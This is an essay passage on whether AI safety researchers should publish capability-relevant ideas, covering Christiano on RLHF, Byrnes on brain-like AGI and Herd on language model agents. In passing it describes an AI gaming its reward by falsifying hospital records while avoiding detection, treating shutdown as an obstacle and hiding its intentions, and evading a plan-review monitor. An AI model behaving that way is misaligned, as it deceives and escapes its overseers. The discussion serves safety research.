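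Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He planned to start with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The first project succeeded, and OpenAI published it. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018 to apply the method to language models. After Irving left, Christiano took over, and some team members began putting the results into products. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

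Two months later Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He had never regarded RLHF as a complete solution, because people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI does, and a system might behave well until it has a chance to do damage. But more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same ingredients, and he thought researchers needed a working basic version before they could study how it failed.

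He also guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated AI progress by only a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He thought RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because developers could get nearly the same results by training a model to imitate good examples, and that someone else would have developed it as its value grew.

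Christiano also argued that some of the time gained by avoiding RLHF would have been lost later, because companies would have invested less while AI systems seemed less useful, then raised spending more suddenly once they noticed what the systems could do. He wanted dangerous capabilities to arrive when the largest training runs already cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden jump in spending. He also expected researchers to do most of the useful safety work once they had systems close to the dangerous ones, so he thought extra time before then was worth less.

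The first commenter on his post was astonished to read this so soon after ChatGPT. They thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. They estimated its effect as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra capabilities research. They also saw little sign that others would soon have done the same work. GPT-3 had been available for a year and a half by their count (in fact, well over two years), and they wrote that only Anthropic had set up its own RLHF process in that time, with many staff who had come from OpenAI. The commenter remembered RLHF researchers arguing earlier that their work mattered because nobody else would do it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that somebody else soon would have.

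Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have caught on by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He cited comparisons that showed a real but modest difference between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained on examples and the other with RLHF. Another participant in the discussion objected that OpenAI had probably tried training on examples and found that it worked less well.

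Their estimates of the delay are hard to compare because they use different units. One participant guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion. The commenter's $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that, or roughly one to two and a half weeks' worth. But the commenter was talking about research. If research received only a tenth of the total, $10 billion would be 20% to 50% of a year's research investment, or about two and a half to six months' worth. Little can be concluded from the investment figures, because the results vary so widely and neither calculation allows for diminishing returns or the possibility that the money would have arrived slightly later anyway.

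Christiano's own account also partly supports his critics. He recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so a successful demonstration gave them reason to reconsider. But the method became commercially valuable only once language models could hold a conversation, and by then many more people had a reason to try it. Christiano thought that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have found this method or something equally good.

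Publication probably had little effect on when ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI developed RLHF and built ChatGPT, so its product team could have used the method even if the company had never published it. Keeping RLHF secret from the public would mainly have slowed OpenAI's rivals. To keep it out of ChatGPT, the safety researchers would have had to withhold it from colleagues in their own company, as Conjecture's policy later allowed, or work somewhere that did not sell AI. H3's designers, by contrast, were outside Anthropic and depended on what it made public.

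## Steven Byrnes on brain-like AGI: publishing the problem and withholding part of the design

The researchers who described induction heads accidentally helped others design a new architecture. Steven Byrnes tries to avoid this by deciding in advance what to discuss. He writes at length about a safety problem in one kind of AGI but says as little as he can about how that kind of AGI would learn.

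Byrnes is a physicist by training. According to his web page *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, he began studying AGI safety in his free time in 2019 and now works at the nonprofit Astera Institute. He compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety. He doesn't want brain-like AGI and expects it will probably kill everyone, but thinks somebody may well build it.

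### What brain-like AGI is

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a system that has people's abilities for the same underlying reasons that people have them. Its developers might reverse-engineer the brain's methods of learning or reinvent them without studying the brain. The system would not have to copy anyone's neurons, and Byrnes expects that its motives would by default be nothing like a human's.

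Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software. In reinforcement learning, a rule called the reward function calculates a numerical reward, and the system learns to act in ways that bring more of it. A model-based system also learns a world model, which predicts what will happen next, and uses it to compare plans before acting.

In Byrnes's picture, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns the world model, and the steering subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the reward function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the cortex to an untrained neural network, which could learn to drive a car or produce language. The steering subsystem makes pain bad, and it makes food good when a person is hungry. Byrnes believes that desires for friendship and justice also come from it, directly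 or indirectly.

A system's knowledge therefore doesn't determine what it wants. Two AGIs that run hospitals could learn the same facts about medicine and people but receive different rewards, one when patients recover and the other when the records show that they have. The second may find that falsifying records is easier than curing patients, and its understanding of hospitals will help it avoid getting caught.

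### Why the reward function matters so much in this design

Byrnes first published his introductory series in early 2022, and in January 2026 he announced a substantial revision in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He expects the source code of a brain-like AGI to have a slot where programmers can put any reward function they like. Nobody knows what reward function, combined with what training, would make the AGI care whether people live or die.

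This question is much less central for a language model. Byrnes argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating human text, which is also why they can often follow instructions sensibly. He thinks imitation also limits them, because they can't work things out far beyond what people have already written. A brain-like AGI would search for any plan that earned a high reward, including plans that exploit a loophole in the programmers' rule.

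It would also keep learning after its developers released it. Byrnes compares its training environment to childhood. Parents can shape how a child behaves at home, but an adult who lives for years in a distant city settles into whatever habits suit them there. He therefore expects the reward function to matter more in the long run than anything the programmers arrange during training.

Programmers who work with reinforcement learning today can correct a bad reward function by trial and error. They train the system, turn it off if it misbehaves, change something and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while, then fail once a system plans well enough to treat being turned off as an obstacle. Such a system might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

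The answer would be much less useful if AGI came from imitation learning instead. Byrnes says that reward design matters for any AGI that learns mainly by reinforcement, so his argument can survive some mistakes about the brain, but it does require that the present kind of language model won't become AGI. As evidence for this, he said in January 2026 that these models could not found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. He guessed that superintelligent brain-like AGI would arrive in 5 to 25 years, but said it could come earlier or later.

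### What Byrnes publishes and what he keeps back

Byrnes publishes the broad design, the safety problem and possible approaches to it. The series explains which parts of the brain he thinks learn and which steer, illustrates the theory with a toy model, and ends with open problems. In the revision, he added an eighth recommended research programme, reward function design. He rates its priority at four stars out of five, or five for work aimed directly at alignment. He complains that researchers in the field have always cared more about how to maximise a reward than about what to reward. Another programme he recommends is working out how the brain produces human social instincts.

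Byrnes mainly withholds how the cortex learns. In a comment on the first post of the series, he called this "the gory details of the neocortical algorithm" and hoped it would be the last thing anyone discovered about the brain. He thought the details would help enormously with building AGI and only slightly with making it safe. He intended to say about as little on the subject as he could get away with, and admitted he had not always been so careful.

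Byrnes also applies this rule when he advises on what other people should fund. He supports connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, even though a complete map of a human brain might seem to help anyone trying to copy one. He argues that connections in the cortex mostly record what a particular brain has learned and show little about how it learned. The steering subsystem, however, contains hundreds of special-purpose circuits, so mapping its connections would reveal a great deal about where human motives come from.

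Conjecture's outline of cognitive emulation left critics asking whether a mechanism existed, whereas Byrnes's readers can challenge specific claims. For example, many evolutionary psychologists think the cortex contains inborn modules, so they can dispute his claim that it learns from scratch. When a reader asked about two particular kinds of network, Byrnes replied that whether the system learns from rewards, and how those rewards are calculated, matters much more for safety than which network does the learning. If that's true, critics can examine the safety problem without the missing details.

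But the published half could still do harm. Anyone who believes Byrnes learns that the cortex is where to look for a general learning method, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. Many of the people able to use this information would already know it. Byrnes estimates that almost all of the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms already study the cortex and the other learning areas, and he describes their work as a tidal wave that he can't slow down. By the same reasoning, his silence about the cortex probably delays progress little.

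He withholds other opinions about AGI design too, and doesn't list them. Outsiders can't tell whether these are important.

### The argument about endgame safety

Other alignment researchers sometimes ask Byrnes for the missing parts. In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, he describes telling them that he won't discuss some aspect of AGI design because "all my opinions are either wrong or infohazards". They protest that they are safety researchers too and that his answers would help them. Byrnes thinks they are trying to do endgame safety too soon.

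Byrnes uses "endgame safety" to mean safety work left until just before people run AGI that could escape control, or even until afterwards. Some of this work can't be done earlier. For example, nobody can check what a bug in each line of an AGI's code would do until the code exists. Byrnes accepts this but rejects two conclusions that people draw from it.

One argument for hurrying is that the endgame should come as soon as possible so that the important work can begin. Byrnes answers that hurrying has the same effect as making every alignment researcher hibernate for several years, because they will get the endgame either way, and without hurrying they also get the years before it.

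The other "bad argument" is that money and people should move from safety research today to the endgame, when researchers will know what AGI looks like and may have early versions to test. Byrnes agrees that they will know more, but says they will also be in a desperate rush, since someone less careful may be about to deploy AGI. Ten times as many people can't finish conceptual work ten times as fast, and people can take years to accept new ideas. The researchers may also discover that the whole approach to AGI was wrong, with no time left to start again.

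A critic complained that hardly anyone believes the first argument as Byrnes stated it. Kaj Sotala, whom Byrnes had cited, argued instead that capabilities research today would lengthen the period in which alignment research is more effective. In one version of this argument, if AGI arrives when little spare computing power is available, its abilities may grow more slowly and leave more time to react. According to the comments on *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, Byrnes added this better argument to his post and regretted his snarky tone. He still disagreed, because he thought there was already far more computing power than AGI would need, and because the argument depends on guessing which obstacles will hold up progress and in what order.

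Another reader argued that delay might also hurt by reducing the share of research that goes to safety. Suppose AI systems will do much of the world's research shortly before AGI arrives. If three organisations have the best systems and one uses its systems for safety, about a third of that research is safety research. Two years later there might be eight such organisations, with still only one working on safety, and the share would fall to an eighth. The reader stressed that this matters only if AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes dangerous.

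### Secret Knowledge X

One commenter thought the real disagreement was about infohazards. The commenter argued that engineers can't solve a problem if they aren't allowed to talk about it freely, and that in the endgame everyone will be able to talk because the dangerous secrets will already be out. Researchers might therefore make more progress by acting as though the endgame had already begun.

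Byrnes answered with a hypothetical case where he has a piece of Secret Knowledge X, which he generously assumes is correct. If he shares X, the commenter will be able to work out Alignment Idea Y, but X is also a key ingredient of AGI. Byrnes proposes to say nothing, because somebody will publish X sooner or later and the commenter can work out Y then. In the meantime, there is plenty of other useful alignment work to do. If a company such as DeepMind discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can work out Y, and the company can take its time because its competitors don't have X.

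This is a good answer to the claim that silence makes progress impossible, because silence only postpones one line of work. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how long Y takes and what else AGI still needs. Suppose others will publish X in year 4, and Y takes three years to develop once its researchers know X. If X is the last missing ingredient, AGI arrives one year after X becomes public. If some other ingredient won't be ready until year 5, AGI arrives then regardless of what happens to X.

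| What the holder of X does now | AGI arrives, if X is the last ingredient | Years available for Y | AGI arrives, if another ingredient takes until year 5 | Years available for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Year 5 | 1 | Year 5 | 1 |
| Publishes X | Year 1 | 1 | Year 5 | 5 |
| Tells a safety team, which keeps the secret | Year 5 | 5 | Year 5 | 5 |

Keeping X secret leaves too little time for Y in both situations. Publishing X is no better if X is the last missing ingredient, because the one-year countdown starts earlier and the world loses four years of other safety work. But if AGI is also waiting on another ingredient, publishing X gives Y the time it needs with no downside.

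Byrnes has made claims that support each assumption. He thinks the obstacle to AGI is missing ideas rather than computing power, which suggests that a key idea could bring it much closer. But he has also described brain research as a puzzle in which one piece does nothing impressive without the others. If many pieces are missing and different people are looking for each, publishing one may hardly change when AGI arrives. His advice to wait relies on the same kind of guess about obstacles that he criticised in the case for hurrying.

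Byrnes's reply to the second bad argument creates a further difficulty for him. If conceptual research takes years and can't be rushed, work on Y should start early whenever Y is a conceptual idea. Waiting for X to become public turns that work into endgame work, with all the disadvantages he listed.

Of the options in the table, telling a safety team in private looks best. Byrnes sets this option aside in a footnote, saying that he may not know the person well, that the person may reasonably want to publish, or that he may not want to burden anyone with secrets, which can be "a giant awful mess". These are sensible reasons not to tell a stranger at a conference, but weaker reasons never to tell anyone, particularly if Y would take a long time.

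The claim that other useful work exists is the easiest to defend. Byrnes points to his own list of projects, a list of 200 open problems in interpretability and much else. A researcher who needs to know X can also plan for each of its possible values, although the effort grows quickly. Three unknown yes-or-no features of a design give eight designs to plan for. One supporter of the post conceded that alignment research can't continue forever without new capabilities. The supporter thought that safety researchers would eventually have run out of things to learn if machine learning had stopped for fifty years in 2007, but that the field was very far from that point.

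It is harder to be confident that whoever discovers X will have a competent safety team. DeepMind has one, but a less favourable example from Byrnes's own field is Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta bases its AI research on theories of the cortex. Hawkins read *Human Compatible*, a book about the dangers of AI, and found its arguments stupid. Byrnes has written long replies to him, including some on Numenta's forum, and reports that Hawkins has kept his views for years despite good counterarguments. If a company led by someone with such views discovered X in secret, it might see no reason to look for Y, and outsiders would not know that they should start looking.

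Even a company with a good safety team might not tell that team about X. Conjecture's rules, for example, would have allowed a project to keep such a discovery from most of the staff.

### Are opinions about AGI design either wrong or dangerous?

Byrnes's remark that his opinions are "either wrong or infohazards" is a persuasive reason for silence only if waiting for others to publish is nearly as good for safety as sharing now. Sharing a wrong opinion does no good, but sharing a correct one, though harmful, might also make Y possible, and that benefit might be greater than the harm. The remark therefore depends on the same assumptions as the argument about Secret Knowledge X.

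In the forum thread *Memetic hazards of AGI architecture posts*, someone with a possible AGI design asked what to do with it (a memetic hazard here is an idea that does harm as it spreads). They were writing a post about a combination of existing techniques that might produce AGI in three to five years, or faster with serious effort, though they admitted it might well not work. They were inclined to discuss it covertly with AI safety researchers, who could judge whether it was feasible and start working out how to align it. They thought aligning a known design would be much easier than aligning one nobody knew.

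One reply endorsed starting with a small private discussion. Another came from someone who had specific ideas about what AI lacked and had decided to keep them private. They reasoned that publishing would speed up AGI if the ideas were right and would probably be neutral if they were wrong, so it was "all downside". But they were willing to reconsider if they came across safety work that hinged on the ideas, which implies that publishing can have an upside. They had also hinted at earlier versions of the ideas in their own safety writing.

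In a longer reply, a commenter told the person that they were probably wrong, but that if they were right, somebody else had probably had the same idea or soon would. The commenter thought that at least 95% of those people would do nothing with it, but that one who acted effectively would be enough. The commenter concluded that secrets don't last long and that disclosure, though irreversible, was probably the person's main option. Byrnes also expects other people to reach the same ideas, but he concludes from this that he can wait.

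The same commenter was wary of consulting advisers privately, because advisers need full information to give good advice and any of them might then do something unwelcome with it. Members of "the AI safety crowd" also disagree about what alignment means, so a competent, well-meaning person can still want a different kind of AGI.

Another participant advised the person to build a small version of the design, saying this would teach them more than any discussion. If they couldn't build it, the participant argued, they were not at the top of the field, so the design was unlikely to be correct and they could safely publish it. A critic objected that someone might copy the small version and scale it up, and that a small version might not show how a large one would behave. The critic also saw no point in publishing a design that its inventor thought was almost certainly wrong.

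The critic's last point is correct. By the earlier formula *p*(*B* − *H*), doubt about a design makes publishing it both less useful and less dangerous, but writing it up and reading it take the same effort. Suppose publishing a correct design would do 2 units of net good, and we subtract 0.2 units for the effort whether or not the design is right. The expected value of publishing is then 0.8 units if the design has a 50% chance of being right, and −0.1 units if the chance is 5%. Doubt can therefore make a useful design not worth publishing, but it can't justify publishing a design that would do net harm if it were right.

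In a reply to an essay in favor of much stricter limits on what counts as an infohazard, Byrnes noted a side benefit of withholding an idea until someone else publishes it. If the idea is wrong, the researcher has lost nothing by spending the time on something else.

Like Wentworth, Byrnes thought an unknown person who announces the next great change in AI does little harm, even if they are right. The harm might be greater if the announcement came from a leader of the field at a major conference, a funder of AI research, an unusually good explainer, or someone who publishes ready-to-run code.

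The person who started the thread decided to stick to research and prototypes until they could prove some of their hypotheses. *ICA Simulacra*, a forum post, better shows how waiting can turn out. Its author had designed a kind of language model agent and kept the post private for about a year for fear of bringing AGI closer. After the excitement over ChatGPT, other people proposed, built and tested similar systems. The author decided that the idea was no longer secret, and that publishing would do more good than harm because they could see ways to align such systems. As Byrnes would have predicted, others supplied the design and the author could then discuss its safety openly. But by then developers were already testing agents they had built without the author's ideas about how to align them.

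## Seth Herd on language model agents: from silence to publication

Seth Herd also kept quiet about language model agents until other people were building them. He had begun holding back ideas much earlier, as a neuroscientist, and his reasons changed as AI changed. He has kept writing about agents since 2023.

### The theory he left out of his papers

From 1999 to 2022, Herd worked in a laboratory that built neural network models of brain functions such as attention, memory and decision-making. He came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments around 2004, and they persuaded him that AGI modelled on the brain was possible in his lifetime and would be hard to align. Herd writes in his LessWrong profile that he became increasingly reluctant to publish his full theories, in case someone used them to speed up AI.

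He finally outlined one of them in *My research agenda and work* (2026). The theory explains how a brain that does most of its work in parallel can produce one thought after another. Neurons that represent a thought keep firing until they run short of resources. Other neurons then start firing, and the pattern of the last thought determines which ones. Someone who thinks of rain might next think of an umbrella, then of the train where they left it. A second system, similar to the one that selects movements, can instead choose the next thought deliberately.

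Herd published parts of this. A 2013 paper used small models to show how brain systems might choose a useful sequence of thoughts, and a 2021 paper covered decision-making in more depth. He left out the general account of how one thought leads to the next, at first because it was too vague to publish and didn't fit the laboratory's funding. He later decided never to publish it because he was worried about AGI.

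Herd now thinks publishing the theory would not have sped up AI, because language models have overtaken brain-like approaches. This is plausible for the AI that companies have built so far. But he also thinks the kind of AGI Steven Byrnes expects could still overtake language models, in which case a theory of how brains think might be useful after all.

Herd still wrote about safety during this silence. In 2018 he published a chapter on how an intelligent agent's goals can change, which he could discuss without explaining how the brain produces thoughts.

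### A language model that manages its own thinking

In 2023, soon after programmers released the early agents AutoGPT and BabyAGI, Herd posted a long description of what he called language model cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture models the mind as several systems, such as memory and attention, that work together. He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was already better than people at fast, automatic thinking. It lacked the systems that people use to direct their thinking, and he expected developers to add them.

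One of these is executive function, the management of one's own thinking. When someone uses a chatbot, the person provides it by setting the goal, judging the answer and deciding what to ask next. In an agent, a short program can do this by calling the language model repeatedly. The program takes a goal from the user and prompts the model to divide it into subgoals and propose an action for the first. After carrying out the action, the program prompts the model to assess whether the action worked, then tries again or moves on. AutoGPT worked roughly like this but often got stuck in loops or strayed from the task. Herd suggested prompting the model to check whether its recent steps looked repetitive, and periodically putting the original goal back into the prompt.

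Another is episodic memory, the memory of particular events. AutoGPT saved text from its earlier steps, searched it for passages similar in meaning to the current situation, and pasted those into the prompt. Herd expected memory and executive function to improve each other. In one of his examples, an agent fails to order a hairbrush, and the program prompts the model to identify which part of the task went wrong. The agent then searches its memory for orders on similar websites if it couldn't complete the order, or for occasions when someone called a hairbrush by another name if it couldn't find one.

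The agent would also use tools. The HuggingGPT system already let a language model choose among image and audio programs by describing them in its prompt. Given between one and 40 examples of correct commands, the model could use these programs, though not reliably.

Herd even sketched a rule for deciding how long to think. The agent estimates the reward and risk of an option, adds a number for time pressure, and predicts the outcome again if

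reward − risk + time pressure < 5

Suppose an agent considering a purchase estimates the reward at 6, the risk at 4 and the time pressure at 1. The total is 3, so the agent makes a second prediction. If that lowers the risk to 1, the total rises to 6 and the rule no longer requires another prediction. If time pressure rises above 10 before the agent decides, the agent looks for a plan that doesn't require the decision. Herd admitted that this looked "insanely arbitrary", but thought people make complex decisions in a similarly arbitrary way.

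The post therefore named the components and gave rough mechanisms that a programmer could try. Herd had taken many of them from public projects, but programmers could test the ideas by writing a short program around an existing model, which costs far less than training a new one. Herd expected individuals and small businesses to contribute to progress, so the post had many more potential users than a theory of training large networks would have.

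### A safety plan in plain English

Herd's safety plan depends on an agent that accepts goals in ordinary language and does much of its thinking in it. A user could give the agent a practical task and also tell it to avoid harm and accept correction. It seemed to Herd that GPT-4 weighed ethical and practical goals much as a well-informed person does. The program would put these goals back into the prompt often enough that they kept guiding the agent. It would also check plans against the goals and flag for human review any plan that might violate an ethical goal, change the agent's goals or remove the agent from human control.

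Herd later developed this check into what he calls internal independent review, in which a separate copy of a model examines a plan or action before the agent carries it out. The review can stop a mistake before it affects the world or enters the agent's memory. For example, if an agent proposes ten harmful actions and the reviewer catches 90% of them, one gets through. But if the reviewer is a copy of the agent's own model and shares its blind spot, all ten might get through. Herd accepts that a highly intelligent model could probably evade the review.

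Herd liked the plan because it had a low alignment tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe. Most of the promising proposals he knew of would have required companies to change how they trained AI, and it was unclear who would pay for that. Agents already need some way to stay on task and catch their own errors, and the same methods can check for harm.

A builder who copies Herd's design has a commercial reason to keep at least part of the check, unlike the builder in the invented replay plan, who had a reason to leave it out. This makes publication safer in one respect, but the safety technique also makes the agent more capable, because an agent that catches its mistakes can work for longer without help.

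Herd also listed weaknesses. A model's text might not reflect the computation that produced it. People could not read everything a capable agent would write, so they would need tools to find the dangerous parts. Developers might also move the agent's thinking out of ordinary language, though some developers have since tried to prevent this. An agent that learns might gradually change how it interprets its goals.

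Herd points out in a footnote that telling an agent never to change its goals could conflict with telling it to accept correction. He hoped that nobody would launch an agent built on GPT-5 from his suggestions "without reading the footnotes". He was joking, but builders can easily copy a design and ignore the author's warnings.

### Why he published in 2023

Before the 2023 post, Herd limited what he said about this approach because he considered it an infohazard, and he suspected many others had done the same. By the time he wrote the post, he thought the approach was mostly no longer secret, since capable people were already turning language models into agents.

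He had evidence for this besides the new agents. While researching the post, he found that David Shapiro had published a book in 2021 about a "natural language cognitive architecture" and had proposed aligning such systems through natural language. Herd found few mentions of Shapiro's work on LessWrong, all of them quick dismissals. So for at least part of the time Herd kept quiet, the outline of the design was already in print and alignment researchers were giving it little attention. Meanwhile, Beren Millidge, who described agents as computers that run on natural language, had seen much the same possibilities by starting from computer science. Millidge and Byrnes both commented on a draft of Herd's post.

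Herd also argued that the neuroscience was public. He wrote that the main principles of how brain systems work together are not very complicated and that prominent published research covers them all. This is a weaker reason, because AI developers may not know what neuroscientists have published. Herd later gave an example himself. He calls theories of how the brain stores new experiences without immediately overwriting old knowledge "old news" in his former field, but says they don't seem to have carried over to AI. In the brain, a separate system centred on the hippocampus learns new experiences quickly and sets them apart, then replays the important ones so that the rest of the brain learns them gradually. A neuroscientist who tells developers which published result they need could still save them time.

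His remaining reason, he wrote, was that by not discussing these agents he had failed to think through their advantages and disadvantages for progress and alignment. He wanted other people to test and improve his ideas so that alignment research could anticipate new systems instead of lagging behind them.

This seems to contradict Nate Soares's report that MIRI's researchers thought more freely when they didn't expect to publish. The difference may be that they could talk to each other privately. Herd doesn't work with a large organisation, and he says he has to seek out conversations with other alignment researchers. For someone in his position, not publishing an idea can mean hardly discussing it at all.

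The only evidence for this drawback is Herd's own account, but it points to a general difficulty with withholding ideas. Researchers have to know what good an idea might do before they can decide whether to keep it secret. Herd could see early on that agents might bring AGI sooner, but he worked out the possible safety benefits in detail only when he started writing for other people. He then concluded that the benefits might outweigh the harm.

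### Predictions that double as blueprints

Herd remained cautious after publishing the 2023 post. Around December 2024, he answered the LessWrong question *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines* by explaining why he thought AGI that acts and learns on its own could arrive within five years. He had been reluctant to make the case clearly because "convincing predictions are also blueprints for progress."

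Forecasting that AGI will arrive by 2029 doesn't help anyone build it. But to persuade a sceptic, the forecaster has to explain what current systems lack, how developers could supply it and why the result would be enough, and a developer could use that explanation as a plan. Herd thought it was a big mistake to rule out early AGI by averaging forecasts that don't model any fast route to it. On that view, forecasts that do model a fast route deserve the most attention, but they are also the most hazardous to publish.

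Herd compromised by discussing the design publicly but withholding some details. He wrote that turning a language model into an agent takes little more than repeatedly telling it to pursue a goal and use its tools, and that the missing parts were better executive function, episodic memory and the ability to keep learning. He thought developers could improve episodic memory fairly easily but would "say no more publicly" about how, and invited readers to message him for details. He mentioned the subject only because working it out would not require a doctorate in computational neuroscience.

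Herd shared the mechanism privately but named the component in public. By his own reasoning, this could not protect much. In the same discussion, a reader who claimed little knowledge of neuroscience or machine learning had watched Anthropic's model Claude play Pokémon and noticed that poor memory was holding it back. The reader wondered how hard it could be to make an AI remember what it had done a few minutes earlier.

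The compromise also made the forecast less persuasive. One sceptical reader agreed that developers could probably improve memory but doubted they could soon make it good enough for practical use. Researchers had described chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, but o1, an OpenAI model that used it systematically, came about two years later. Driverless cars had taken far longer to get from impressive demonstrations to ordinary roads. The reader added that systems with more interacting parts are harder to test and train.

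Herd replied that chatbot developers he knew already found simple memory systems useful, although searching the memory became too slow as it grew. He conceded that a system with many parts would be clumsier to train, and that an AGI able to learn anything might need up to three years to start doing substantial work. The reader was still not convinced. They could raise a good objection without knowing the private details, but could not tell from Herd's public answer whether he knew a way round it.

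Herd nevertheless decided that the alignment field needed to hear the argument. More and more talented people were working directly on AGI, and he thought the field "should not bet on their incompetence" by hiding what it knew and hoping that nobody would rederive it. Byrnes also expects others to rederive unpublished ideas, but he takes that as a reason to wait, while Herd concluded that safety researchers had to start preparing before the missing parts arrived.

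He soon published more about memory. In April 2025 he wrote a post on why language model AGI would have memory and how memory would change its alignment. In June 2026, he and researchers from the group Aether published a series on continual learning, which is learning that continues after a system is deployed.

### Publishing without advocating

In February 2026, Herd wrote about metacognitive skills, which are used to manage and check one's own thinking. An example is remembering to check a sum when the answer matters. He suspected that weak metacognition was a large part of why language models seem brilliant at some tasks and incompetent at others.

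His main evidence came from Kargupta and colleagues (2025), who compared recordings of people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. The people spent much more time than the models thinking about how to approach the problem. The models could use many of the same strategies as people but often didn't when doing so would have helped. Kargupta and colleagues also tried prompting models with the kinds of thinking that worked best on each task, which helped substantially in some cases but made performance worse almost as often.

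Herd took these results as a sign that developers could make fairly easy improvements, and said this was a big part of why he wrote when he did. He was drawing attention to a neglected opportunity, which Bostrom warns against as an attention hazard.

But Herd also expected better metacognition to help alignment. Developers plan to use AI for alignment research, and he feared that these AIs would produce convincing but mistaken plans and tell their users what they wanted to hear. A model that noticed its own errors would be a safer assistant. It might also stop itself from saving to memory a new goal that conflicted with most of its training and instructions. If its basic aims were bad, however, better metacognition would only help it pursue them more competently.

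Early in the post, Herd wrote, "I'm not advocating for this." He said that work was under way and that the benefits for alignment might outweigh the danger. In a footnote, he explained that he had been unsure whether to publish but decided that understanding the implications for alignment mattered more than the small speed-up from spreading the ideas. He also thought that improving metacognition faster than other capabilities would probably do more good than harm.

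That is close to advocacy, whatever he calls it. A developer could reasonably conclude that metacognition is neglected, and that improving it is fairly easy and probably good. In June 2026, Herd hoped that better metacognition would improve AI's help with alignment faster than it accelerated capabilities, and said it wasn't clear how hard anyone was trying to achieve this.

In his footnote, Herd also admits that he could not know the result of publishing, because a small speed-up might be disastrous and a small advantage in alignment might be decisive. This uncertainty gives no reason to prefer publication to silence, so his decision depended on believing that metacognition helps with catching errors more than with other abilities, and that developers would work on it anyway. He gave reasons for both beliefs but no estimate of either effect.

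Elsewhere in the post, Herd illustrated careful ethical thinking with the decision whether to publish an alignment idea that could also improve capabilities. A researcher might spend hours estimating how important the choice is, predicting its effects on alignment and capabilities, asking other people and adding everything up. They should also estimate how much a wish for recognition and a better career biases them towards publishing, and how much a tendency to overestimate the idea's effect on capabilities biases them towards silence.

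The second bias is easier to miss because secrecy looks selfless. Herd's theory of thought may be an example. He withheld it because he thought it was dangerous, but later decided it wasn't.

### What developers had built by 2026

In *My research agenda and work*, Herd compared his early predictions with later events and judged his 2023 work on adding programs to language models "largely wrong about speed and ordering." He had warned readers that year not to expect long delays, and had guessed that "by next week" somebody would probably make an agent ask people for help when it got stuck. AutoGPT and similar agents did not quickly become useful, even with searchable memories and prompts for managing their thinking.

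By June 2026, he could point to early versions of most of the parts he had described. His examples include two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and another agent called OpenClaw.

| Part of the design | What Herd described in 2023 | What he reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive function | Prompts that set subgoals, check results and restore the main goal | Coding agents keep plans and lists of subgoals, and repeat current goals in prompts; this work is "just getting off the ground" |
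| Episodic memory | Searches of text saved from earlier steps | Notes in coding agents and searchable memory in OpenClaw are becoming useful |
| Deliberate reasoning | Repeated rounds of thinking directed at a goal | Developers concentrated heavily on chain of thought, as he had predicted |
| Review before action | A check of plans against the agent's goals, with a person called in for dangerous ones | An automatic mode in Claude Code and Codex is a minimal version |

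Herd made this comparison himself, and general predictions like "agents will have memory" are easier to get right than specific ones. But it does show that he was wrong to expect programs wrapped around the model to supply most of the deliberate thinking. Developers instead made great progress by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and Herd wrote in his 2026 post on metacognition that these models largely eclipsed earlier attempts to add particular thinking strategies from outside. A builder who followed his 2023 post closely might therefore have worked on the less productive part of the problem.

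Herd has also become less confident in the safety plan. He wrote in an earlier version of his profile that people could probably build and align language model agents more autonomous and competent than humans, and that such an agent could probably stay aligned even if it became much smarter than people. In the version online in September 2026, he thinks the methods will probably work until agents are about as autonomous and competent as a person, but "then it gets really dicey".

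### What silence delayed and what it cost

Herd's silence probably delayed very little. His theory of thought concerned a kind of AI that language models overtook, and other people built the first language model agents without his help. Shapiro had published a similar design two years before Herd's post. Publication seems to have made little difference to capabilities either, because the agents Herd described remained unreliable for years afterward. Nobody has traced whether developers used his suggestions, so a small effect in either direction is possible.

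Earlier publication would not have helped every part of the safety plan. A reviewer that reads an agent's reasoning works only if the agent can reason in readable language, so Herd could not have tested such a reviewer on the small brain models of his academic career. He and Byrnes had already suggested a similar way to align human-like systems that learn from rewards, so at least some of the idea was available before 2023.

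Research on memory had more to gain from an early start. Herd had been writing about changing goals since 2018, and in 2023 he warned that an agent's interpretation of its goals could drift as it learned. But he didn't discuss memory and alignment more fully until 2025, and the series with Aether appeared when coding agents were already keeping notes. If he had begun discussing agents a year or two earlier, safety researchers might have had more time to study the problem before developers added memory to their products.

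They might also have ignored him, as they had ignored Shapiro. More than three years after the 2023 post, Herd writes that he still hasn't been able to get enough careful criticism of his ideas to know whether they are wishful thinking. He increasingly suspects that people who care about safety should build human-like language model agents, because he sees no way to persuade the whole world to pause and thinks other kinds of AGI would be harder to align. He has not started helping to build them, because he lacks that criticism.

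## Readable reasoning: a safety plan that developers must know about

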